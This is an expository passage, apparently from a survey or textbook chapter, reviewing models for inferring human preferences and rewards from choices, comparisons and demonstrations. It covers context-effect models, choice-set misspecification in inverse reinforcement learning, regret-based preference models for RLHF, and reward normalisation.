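Zhang and colleagues' DeepHalo is a neural network that allows for corrections that depend on several other options at once. The network converts each option's attributes into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the set, and uses the average to adjust each option's numbers. One round of adjustment covers the effect of single other options, a second round adds the effect of pairs, and so on. The researcher chooses the number of rounds, which limits how large a combination can matter. In the basic design, the average is the only part of the network that changes from set to set.

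Zhang and colleagues judged the model by how well it predicted choices. The usual measure is the *negative log-likelihood*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. On data about how people chose to travel for shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Luce's formula averaged 1.726 per trip, a model with corrections for single other options averaged 1.569, and DeepHalo averaged 1.526. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 18%, 21% and 22% for the chosen option. Corrections for single options therefore produced most of the gain. On the data used for fitting, going beyond pairs improved DeepHalo's score only from 1.5339 to 1.5331.

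Making the utility function more flexible can improve a model as much as adding a context effect. On 81,086 trips in London, a neural model with fixed utilities scored 0.683 (lower is better), compared with 0.698 for a version of the linear context logit. DeepHalo did best, at 0.643. But on Expedia hotel bookings, the version of the linear context logit did better than the neural model.

Zhang and colleagues point out that choices don't determine the separate corrections. In DeepHalo, an option's own utility is the utility it would have in a set by itself, but choosing from a set of one reveals no preference. When people choose between Coke and 7-Up, the log-odds combine each drink's own utility with its correction for the presence of the other, and only the total is identifiable.

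The effect of a third option on those log-odds is also identifiable. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example in which Coke and 7-Up each have half the market when they are the only drinks. When Pepsi is added, Coke gets 1%, 7-Up 50% and Pepsi 49%. The effect of Pepsi is to lower the log-odds of Coke against 7-Up from 0 to $\ln(0.01/0.50)$, or −3.91. But these shares could also come from customers with fixed utilities, half of whom want a cola and nearly always prefer Pepsi to Coke. A large correction fitted to pooled data may therefore reflect a mixture of tastes, as in the divided office.

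### Modelling someone who is unsure what each option is worth

In the model by Howes and colleagues, a person has fixed utilities but can only estimate them, so she also compares the options attribute by attribute.

She begins with a rough estimate of each option's utility:

$$\tilde{u}_i \sim \mathcal{N}(u_i, \sigma^2)$$

The chooser estimates each option's utility as the true utility plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. She also compares every pair of options on every attribute and notes which is higher, or that they are about equal if the difference is within some tolerance. For each comparison, with probability $\varepsilon$, she instead picks "higher", "lower" or "equal" at random. She then combines the estimates and comparisons with what she knows about such options in general, works out the expected utility of each, and chooses the option with the highest.

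A simplified case shows how comparisons alone can produce an attraction effect. Suppose Alice scores taste and cheapness from 0 to 10 and values a lunch at the sum of the two scores. She knows only how the lunches rank on each attribute, and before comparing them she thinks every score is equally likely. On each attribute, the better of two lunches then has an expected score of 6.7 and the worse one 3.3. The eggplant lunch tastes better and the turkey lunch is cheaper, so each has an expected total of 10.

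Now the caterer adds a ham lunch that tastes worse than the other two and is priced between them, at $9. With three lunches, the expected scores for first, second and third place are 7.5, 5 and 2.5. Eggplant comes first on taste and last on price, so its total is still 10. Turkey comes second on taste and first on price, so its total is 12.5. Ham gets 7.5. Alice now picks turkey, although she values taste and cheapness the same as before. In the full model, her rough estimates also count, so the shift is smaller. If she knew each lunch's utility exactly, the comparisons would add no information and the effect would disappear.

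#### Making the model usable

An observer can't easily work backwards from choices with this model. To predict one choice, they would have to average over all the options that could have produced Alice's estimates and comparisons. They can't see those estimates and comparisons, so they would also have to average over all their possible values. Both calculations are too slow to repeat for every choice and every possible set of weights.

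De Peuter and colleagues replace the two calculations with neural networks. They simulate many people with different weights, noise levels and option sets. They train the first network to predict the true utilities from a simulated person's noisy estimates and comparisons. Because training penalises squared error, the network's best possible prediction is the expected utility that the model requires. They train the second network, the *surrogate*, to predict the simulated choices from the options, weights and noise levels, without using the estimates or comparisons. The observer can then adjust the weights and noise levels until the surrogate's predictions fit real choices.

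The approximation is good but not exact. On sets of three gambles, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the slower original method 92.3% of the time. The surrogate reproduced the range of attraction effects in the original model, but responded less than the original did to changes in the noise in people's estimates.

De Peuter and colleagues also built a combined model. The average option first changes the weights, as in the linear context logit, and then the surrogate predicts the choice. They added this because the surrogate treats each attribute separately, so it can't represent effects such as average taste changing the weight of price.

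### How well the models predict choices

De Peuter and colleagues compared five models on four sets of human choices. In the first, people chose among three hotels described by price and rating. In the second, they judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and the models used six geometric measures of each district. In the third, the Car-Alt dataset, people chose among six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars with 21 attributes. The fourth comes from the study by Dumbalska and colleagues in which people chose among three houses.

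The table gives the total negative log-likelihood on choices that the researchers had kept out of the fitting, so lower is better:

| Choices | Bradley–Terry | Bower and Balzano | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars (Car-Alt) | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
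| Houses | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model did significantly better than the three older models on hotels, districts and houses. Bower and Balzano's model did no better than Bradley–Terry on any dataset. On cars, the linear context logit did best, though its lead over the surrogate could be due to chance (p > 0.2). De Peuter and colleagues think the surrogate had too few option sets to learn from. Some car attributes, such as price relative to income, depended on the participant, so the researchers couldn't generate realistic new sets and had to train the networks on the few that appeared in the data.

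The gains are small for any single choice. Bradley–Terry gave the chosen hotel a typical probability of 39%, and the surrogate gave it 41%. For houses, the combined model raised the figure from 53% to 55%. The result for districts is also hard to interpret. People saw only two districts at a time, and all the models used a simple weighted sum for utility, so the linear context logit may have done better there because people's utilities were curved.

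The surrogate is also harder to fit. Its likelihood has several peaks, so the answer depends on where the search starts, and each fit used up to 50 starting points. In single runs on one test set from each dataset, neither the surrogate nor the combined model beat the linear context logit on average. The advantage in the table depends on running the search many times and keeping the best result.

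The surrogate helps most when there is little data. De Peuter and colleagues simulated an interview with each of 75 people from the house study. A program picked the most informative question from those the person had answered, looked up the answer, updated its estimates and repeated this 25 times. At every step after the first answer, the surrogate and the combined model predicted the person's remaining choices significantly better than the three older models. The linear context logit has to learn each context effect from the data, while the surrogate starts with several built in.

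### Better predictions and worse utilities

All of these results are about predicting choices. In reward learning, the observer wants to know the utilities, and a model that predicts choices better can still estimate the utilities less accurately.

De Peuter and colleagues' paper tests this on human data only with the voting districts. The study that collected the choices also asked small groups of people to rank six larger sets of districts by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to the paired choices, ranked the districts by the utilities it gave, and measured the agreement with people's rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

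| Model | Agreement without restrictions | Agreement with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.16 | not applied |
| Bower and Balzano | 0.22 | not applied |
| Linear context logit | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| Surrogate | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| Combined model | −0.04 | 0.53 |

Without restrictions, the three models that predicted choices best all gave utilities that ran slightly or clearly against people's own rankings. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness. Because the models used one set of weights for everybody, the flexible ones could account for those differences with context effects that weren't there.

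The researchers then restricted the context effects. For the linear context logit, they penalised large entries in $A$. For the other two models, they assumed in advance that people rarely make mistakes when comparing attributes and have very noisy estimates of overall utility, so that disagreement between participants would count as noise. Agreement rose to 0.62 for the surrogate, far higher than for Bradley–Terry.

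This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers tuned the restrictions on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the test. The reported significance (p < 0.001) is stronger than six rankings alone could give, so they probably counted repeated fits to the same data. They also set the noise in people's estimates near 25, well outside the range they describe using to train the networks for this task, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the psychology in the model.

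De Peuter and colleagues also tested recovery in simulations where they knew the true weights. In one, a simulated engineer compared designs for the front of a car, and the observer could recommend a good design after about ten questions. But the surrogate generated the engineer's choices, so the simulation shows that an observer with the right model can recover utilities from a modest number of answers, but doesn't test whether the surrogate is the right model for people.

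### Learning preferences without utilities

Srivastava and Schrater reject the assumption that all these models share, that there is a utility to recover. Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, give a formula for how desirable an option seems that uses only a person's past choices:

$$R(x) = \frac{\sum_c p(r \mid x, c)\, p(x \mid c)\, p(c \mid o)}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)\, p(c \mid o)}$$

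Each $c$ is a kind of situation the person remembers. The term $p(r \mid x, c)$ is how often option $x$ was acceptable in that situation, $p(x \mid c)$ is how often it was available, and $p(c \mid o)$ is how strongly the current options $o$ remind the person of that situation. "Acceptable" means only that the person took the option, perhaps because it was the nearest.

The main example comes from Luce and Raiffa. A diner prefers salmon to steak, then learns that the restaurant also serves frog legs and orders steak. Suppose that he has found salmon acceptable 70% of the time and steak 30% in modest restaurants, and the reverse in good ones. If seeing frog legs on the menu makes him 60% sure that this restaurant is good, the probability that the salmon is acceptable is $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.46$, compared with 0.54 for the steak.

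The universal logit can represent such a reversal, because it gives an option different utilities in different sets without contradiction. Srivastava and Schrater therefore went too far in their earlier paper when they argued that no utility function could do so, even one that depended on the option set. A diner with a stable liking for well-cooked steak would also switch, because he would learn something about the chef from the menu.

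Their account does draw attention to what people have encountered before, which the other models leave out. They cite an experiment by Vlaev and colleagues in which people paid to avoid electric shocks. People paid much more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks were mild than when they were severe. An observer who saw only one of these conditions would badly misjudge how strong the aversion was in the other.

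Srivastava and Schrater consider a utility ranking good enough only if the person's preferences are consistent and transitive, and the person remembers as many situations that include $x$ but not $y$ as situations that include $y$ but not $x$. They note that this second condition holds when every option is always available, as economists often assume, and in experiments that show people every option equally often. That could be one reason utility works well in the laboratory. The condition is less likely to hold for someone who has rarely been able to afford half of the options.

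As worded, the condition about history seems too weak, because it doesn't account for how good the alternatives were. Suppose Alice chose eggplant the one time she saw it with turkey. She also remembers three menus on which eggplant lost to something better and three on which turkey beat something worse. If the menu with both lunches counts twice as much as each of the others, eggplant scores $2/(2+3) = 0.40$ and turkey scores $3/(2+3) = 0.60$. Her choices are consistent and both lunches appeared on four menus, yet the formula gives a higher score to the one she likes less.

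The theory is also hard to test against the others. It reproduces the main context effects, but Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge that much of its explanatory power comes from their assumptions about people's earlier preferences. To use it, an observer needs a record of a person's past choices and the alternatives available each time. Online shops may have such records, but most annotation projects don't.

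### The cost of a wrong model of the person

An observer could instead treat context effects and other biases as noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases to test how much this would reduce the accuracy of the inferred rewards. They used simulation because nobody knows real people's true rewards, so there would be nothing to check the inferences against. The biases concerned planning, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, so the results apply to choices from menus only by analogy.

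A person's bias often helped the observer infer their reward, provided the observer knew the bias exactly. For every type of bias except loss aversion, there was at least one strength at which the observer learned more about the reward than from a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever her preferred speed, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about her reward. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. With four possible rewards, watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty. Noisy choices likewise carry information about the size of a preference because they vary with it.

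An observer who wrongly assumed the biases were random noise did much worse, and sometimes would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their initial beliefs. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because she hadn't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one, and the observer concluded that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often still better than assuming noise. This suggests that a rough model of context effects is better than none, provided the effects exist.

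Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observed actions and any model, there is a true pattern of behaviour almost identical to the model for which the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. The construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the observer happened to see.

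Under a further assumption, they prove a reassuring bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the numbers that define the reward. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's choice probabilities $\tilde{\pi}$ are from the person's true ones $\pi^*$, and is zero when they agree. Halving $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ halves the bound. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward.

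The bound requires the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards as the reward changes. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify the reward, which comparisons often don't. The bound probably doesn't cover De Peuter and colleagues' surrogate, because a likelihood with several peaks doesn't curve downwards everywhere.

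Hong and colleagues tested the idea with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. An observer had to infer the pad's location from how they played. People often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers changed the assumed behaviour from near-perfect play towards an imitation of the ten players, the error in the inferred location shrank steadily. This is a favourable test, because each change brought the assumed behaviour closer to how the players actually behaved. Someone building a model of context effects doesn't know which changes would do that, and choices can't fully reveal both a person's biases and their values.

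### Choosing a model

A sensible first model has fixed utilities that can be curved, so that the tenth dollar can matter less than the first. The observer doesn't need a context model unless it predicts new choices better than this one. If people have only chosen between two options at a time, the observer should collect some choices from randomly assigned sets of three before fitting a context model.

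When the same few options recur, corrections for each other option are the simplest method, and they need no attributes. When the options are new each time but have measurable attributes, the linear context logit is quick to fit, and a penalty on $A$ keeps it from fitting spurious context effects. The surrogate is worth the extra work if each person answers only a few questions about options with a few known attributes. It works only for sets of a fixed size and needs many realistic sets for training. DeepHalo suits an observer who has a lot of data and mainly wants to predict choices.

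Chatbot answers don't come with a short list of attributes. De Peuter and colleagues say that a developer could describe answers with such a list and apply their model, but that the model wouldn't account for how people read and interpret the answers. For now, a developer may do better to vary which answers appear together and to estimate separate weights for different annotators, because differences between people can be mistaken for context effects.

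The observer should check any model's utilities against something other than choices of the same kind, such as rankings of larger sets or judgements of single options, and should keep that data out of fitting and tuning. In the district study, a developer who picked a model by its predictions alone would have chosen one whose utilities ranked the districts almost at random. It also helps to compute the utilities for several menus. If eggplant ranks above turkey on some menus the caterer might offer and below it on others, she should record the preference together with the menu instead of giving each lunch a single number.

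## Inferring reward from demonstrations and trajectories

Suppose the caterer watches Alice make her own lunch in the office kitchen. Alice takes some turkey from the fridge, toasts two slices of bread and sits down. Alice had no menu, so the caterer has to decide what else Alice could have done before learning anything about her tastes.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function that would explain behaviour of this kind. It is the inverse of reinforcement learning, which finds good behaviour for a given reward function. At each step the person is in a *state* (where she is standing, what is in the fridge) and takes an action that leads to another state. The sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and its total reward serves as the utility of an option.

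### Options that nobody displays

Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from an option set. When a person compares two robot trajectories, the set is the two on the screen. When she demonstrates a task, it is every trajectory she could have carried out, and the observer has to imagine it. People also do things that are not trajectories, such as speaking or pressing a switch. A *grounding function* $\psi$ therefore turns each option $c$ into the robot trajectory it would lead to, and the choice follows Luce's formula:

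$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $C$ is the option set and $r$ is the reward of a trajectory. Suppose Alice can press a robot's off switch, which makes it stand still, or let it carry out its plan. If she presses the switch 88% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, standing still is worth 2 more to her than the robot's plan.

Instructions work the same way. If Alice tells a robot "Do not go into the water", it could obey by never moving. But she could have told it to stay put, and she didn't, so her instruction is also evidence that she wants it to go somewhere.

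If the option set is imagined, a person can search through far more possibilities than anyone could show her. But as Jeon and colleagues point out, the observer may imagine the wrong options.

### When an unavailable option looks like a disliked one

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices, although a cheaper, larger packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

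The same thing can happen with Alice's sandwiches. Suppose eggplant, turkey and tuna have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for Alice, but the canteen always sells out of eggplant before she arrives. The caterer sees only what Alice buys. He knows her utilities for turkey and tuna, and thinks her utility for eggplant is equally likely to be 2 or −2. If he assumes that all three sandwiches were available, he expects Alice to buy turkey or tuna 33% of the time if she likes eggplant and 96% of the time if she dislikes it. One purchase therefore raises his probability that she dislikes eggplant from 50% to 74%, and more purchases make him more confident in this mistake, with five raising the probability to over 99%. If he had known that the eggplant was sold out, the probability would have stayed at 50%.

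Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on four grids with patches of lava and a goal. Each simulated person gave the best demonstration in her own option set, and a robot inferred her reward while assuming she had a different set. The table gives the average reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the right set. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Option set the robot assumed | Could the person take the best option? | Average loss |
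|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

Adding extra options to the robot's set does little harm if the person chose the best option in that set, because she would indeed have turned the others down. It can do more harm when the best option was unavailable to her, as with Alice's eggplant. In the worst simulations, the person picked the better of two bad paths, which was also the worst path in the robot's set. The robot concluded that she wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. Such failures were rare. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, and a single run with a loss of 24.7 seems to account for about half of the total behind the 2.06.

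The researchers chose these option sets at random, but they also tried a more natural mistake, in which a simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although stopping elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed she had considered stopping and chosen to walk through lava instead, and it lost 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large option set, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But assuming a large set also misled the caterer about eggplant. They also suggest that a robot could check its assumed set with the person, which seems the better advice where practical. The caterer could do this by asking what was on the shelf.

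### Continuing or stopping

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate, so developers often show people two *segments*, short stretches of a robot's trajectory, and ask which is better. The usual model adds up the reward in each segment and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the segments are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices, as in the lunch example. But if the task can end early, the constant can reverse what the robot should do.

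Suppose a robot carries lunches around an office, can stop at any time, and receives no reward after stopping. It should keep going for ever if the reward for each step is +1, but stop at once if it is −1. When Alice compares two uneventful ten-step segments, each totals 10 under the first reward function and −10 under the second, so both functions predict that she will choose each segment half the time. If the robot drops a lunch in one segment, lowering that segment's total by 3, both predict that she will choose the other 95% of the time. The two functions make the same predictions for any pair of segments of equal length, so such comparisons cannot distinguish them.

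Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a grid in which a robot loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If the −1 becomes +1, the robot should avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the rewards. They saw this problem in their own experiments, where, until they added a fix, learning from summed rewards failed badly in tasks that could end early. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often make every task last a fixed number of steps, which makes it harmless to add a constant to each step's reward.

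Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal the constant if people judged segments by summed reward. Adding $c$ to every step changes the difference in total reward between segments of $m$ and $n$ steps by $c(m-n)$. Given uneventful segments of two and five steps, Alice would choose the shorter one 95% of the time if each step were worth −1, and 5% if each were worth +1.

### Three accounts of how people judge a segment

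Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge a trajectory segment by adding up the rewards in it. For example, one segment might show a car speeding towards a wall and end before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total because it leaves out the crash, while the second includes the penalty for the scrape. Most people would probably still prefer the second.

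Their alternative is *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible course. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward still to come from state $s$ if the robot does its best from there. For a segment that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_T$ and involves no chance,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\right)$$

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third score, the *bootstrapped return*. It adds to the summed reward whatever the person expects to follow:

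$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T)$$

The asterisk has gone because $V$ is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong. In the grid where each step costs 1, three segments of two steps show how the scores differ (the bootstrapped return here assumes that the person's estimate is right):

| Distance from goal, start to end | Summed reward | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
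|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 to 7 | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| 9 to 7 | −2 | 0 | −9 |

Someone who judges by summed reward is indifferent among all three segments. Someone who judges by regret is indifferent between the two that approach the goal, and 98% of the time chooses either of them over the one that retreats. Someone who judges by bootstrapped return cares where the robot ends up, so she prefers the first segment and is indifferent between the other two.

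A person who judges a single segment by regret is still making a comparison, because she compares the segment with a course of action she hasn't been shown. If luck plays a part, she compares decisions instead of results. The regret of each step is then $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, where $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected total if the robot takes action $a_t$ and does its best afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win looks good when judged by summed reward but is a mistake when judged by regret.

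#### What each kind of judgement can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which actions are best in every state. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. Segments that no other segment beats are therefore optimal, and if the data include every possible segment, together they contain every optimal action. This is enough for a robot that will work in the same environment, though it doesn't recover the reward function itself. An unknown constant added to the reward is no longer a problem, because a person who judges by regret has already compared continuing with stopping.

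Comparisons based on summed reward offer no such guarantee. They can leave the size of a prize undetermined, as well as the constant. Suppose a robot can play safe for 0, or gamble on an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent person who judges by total reward will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the rankings don't show whether the robot should gamble. Comparisons between single steps also can't reveal the *discount factor*, which sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Language-model training usually treats a whole answer as a single step, so its comparisons can't reveal the discount factor either.

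### How people judged a delivery game

To see which account fits real judgements, Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game about a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars of game money, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move usually cost 1 or 2. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. After practising, people compared pairs of segments. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

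The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate each segment's score and had to fit only a scale for each model. The average negative log-likelihood was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for a coin toss. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 57% and 54% for a person's actual choice. When the difference in summed reward was held constant, people's choices still correlated with how much a segment improved the van's prospects, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

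The researchers then learned reward functions from the judgements. With 18 to 91 judgements, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With 181 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The comparison favoured the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of segments only to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than a van moving at random.

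This is fairly good evidence that people look beyond the segment, but weaker evidence for regret in particular. Nothing in the game was random, so the experiment couldn't distinguish caring about good decisions from caring about good prospects. The researchers had also taught everyone the rules. Judging by regret requires knowing the best course of action, and people often ask a machine for help because they don't know it.

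### Judgements based on mistaken beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy address this weakness. Suppose Alice wants a robot to reach treasure at the right edge of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. She will then prefer a segment in which the robot heads left, so an observer who assumes that she judges by regret and that she knows the layout will infer that she likes the left edge for its own sake.

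With the bootstrapped return, the observer estimates $r$ and $V$ together. The left-hand edge gets a high $V$ because Alice expects good things to follow, while the treasure gets the high reward. The observer can separate the two using the data because a segment passes through many states but ends in only one. Similarly, a chess player may prefer games in which she takes the queen, but only because she expects to win them.

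Marklund and Van Roy prove that if $r$ and $V$ together fit all such preferences, $r$ ranks whole futures as the person does, however wrong her beliefs are. They assume that some reward function represents her goals, and that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. They also assume she believes that no segment permanently changes the long-run pattern of events. If people instead judge segments by summed reward, the method still works, because it can set $V$ to zero everywhere. But if they judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs, none of the three models recovers their goals.

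The evidence so far comes from simulations. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one of them believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered their common goal from either person's choices, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same place, because $V$ then cancels, and any study of this kind could easily pair segments this way.

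The bootstrapped return also weakens the case for using segments of different lengths to find the constant. In the proof, each step's recovered reward is relative to the long-run average reward the person expects. If Alice expects uneventful walking to continue forever, she will be indifferent between two steps of it and five, whether each is worth +1 or −1. If she expects the robot to stop eventually and earn nothing afterwards, the average is zero and the constant can be recovered. So researchers should tell people what happens after a segment ends, just as they should tell them what happens if they refuse every lunch. The simulation did not test this, because Marklund and Van Roy shifted and rescaled the learned rewards before measuring the error.

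### Teaching people to judge as the model assumes

Developers could influence people to choose as a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that already describes their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some people each segment's summed reward or regret, taught others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group. They asked a control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked the third group either which path had better immediate outcomes, to match summed reward, or which reflected better decision-making, to match regret.

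| What the researchers changed | Target | People (changed / control) | Judgements closer to target? | Better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Taught people to calculate it | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
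| Taught in one game, tested in another | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught in one game, tested in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the score is only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. Most of the other groups were small, and the researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs. The most instructive result is in the third row, where people learned to judge by summed reward but the learned reward function got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what summed reward leaves undetermined. Getting people to follow a model doesn't help if their answers then lack the information the robot needs.

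Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the van ended up, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

One objection is that these interventions shape the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change only how people turn a reward function into choices, not the reward function itself. That reasonably describes their experiments, in which everyone had learned a fixed table of rewards. It is less clear that it holds for someone who has to supply the values herself and may be working them out as she answers. The paper cites research that treats annotators' judgements as closer to survey answers than to readings of a stable preference.

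The objection doesn't rule out every intervention, because every question has to be worded somehow. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to guess whether they should judge the decision or the result, and telling them which seems harmless. Training people to ignore something they care about is riskier. If Alice learns to judge only immediate outcomes, she may approve of a robot that has just left a tea towel on a hot stove. Developers could guard against this by asking people who haven't had the training whether they like how the finished robot behaves.

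### Fixing the missing numbers by assumption

Watching a person decide whether to stop might seem to settle whether each step is worth +1 or −1. It does so only if the observer knows what stopping itself is worth. In the standard model of noisy demonstrations, the probability of an action follows Luce's formula, with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows in place of utility. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe every reward function that fits the same behaviour as $r$:

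$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + k(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[k(s')]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state, and $k$ can be any number for each state. It is as if someone paid Alice $k(s)$ in each state and charged her in advance for the payment she expected in the next state. Over time the payments and charges cancel, except for the first payment, which she can no longer affect. Demonstrations therefore leave one number undetermined for each state.

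Suppose Alice has a lunch subscription. Each day she keeps it with probability 73% or cancels it for good, after which nothing more happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, both of these reward functions fit:

| Account of Alice | Reward for keeping | Reward for cancelling | Keeps it on an ordinary day | Keeps it on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling costs nothing | −0.18 | 0 | 73% | 45% |
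| Cancelling is a nuisance | −0.31 | −1.31 | 73% | 73% |

In the first account, Alice usually keeps the subscription even though the average lunch is slightly worse than no lunch, because she may want one tomorrow. Records of ordinary days cannot show which account is right, but the two make different predictions if the caterer announces that the business is closing tonight, so that the subscription will end whatever Alice does. The first predicts that Alice will keep it for the last day 45% of the time, and the second predicts 73%.

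A *normalisation* is an extra assumption that picks out one of the reward functions that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows any assumption that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s)$$

The researcher chooses weights $\mu$ on the actions and the weighted average reward $g$ required in each state. Putting all the weight on doing nothing and setting $g$ to zero gives the traditional assumption in economics that doing nothing has zero reward. Equal weights, with $g$ also zero, make the rewards in each state sum to zero. The method first estimates how often people take each action, then solves an equation for the one reward function that meets the chosen condition.

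Comparing two policies (rules for acting) needs no normalisation if the environment and the discount factor stay the same, because every reward function that fits gives the same difference in value between them. Both accounts of Alice imply that keeping the subscription for ever would be worse than cancelling today by 1.8. This figure leaves out her daily whims, which a fixed rule would ignore. The normalisation matters when the environment changes, as on the last day, or when someone wants to interpret the rewards themselves as likes and dislikes.

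A normalisation needs a good reason. Setting the reward for cancelling to zero is sensible if Alice can cancel with one click, but not if she has to spend an hour on the phone. Van der Laan and colleagues similarly suggest that knowledge of the setting can justify giving an outside option a reward of zero. Measurements provide a stronger justification. In medicine, for example, a researcher with separate records of how patients fared under standard care can set $g$ from those outcomes. Making the rewards sum to zero is the hardest choice to defend, because it assumes that the good and bad options in each state balance out.

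Every reward function in the family fits equally well, so a good fit is no evidence for the normalisation. Nor is it evidence for the model of the person, because some reward function perfectly fits any pattern of behaviour in which each action sometimes occurs. The method will therefore return precise numbers even for someone who is confused, misinformed or choosing from fewer options than the observer supposes.

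## Deciding which comparative effects count as values

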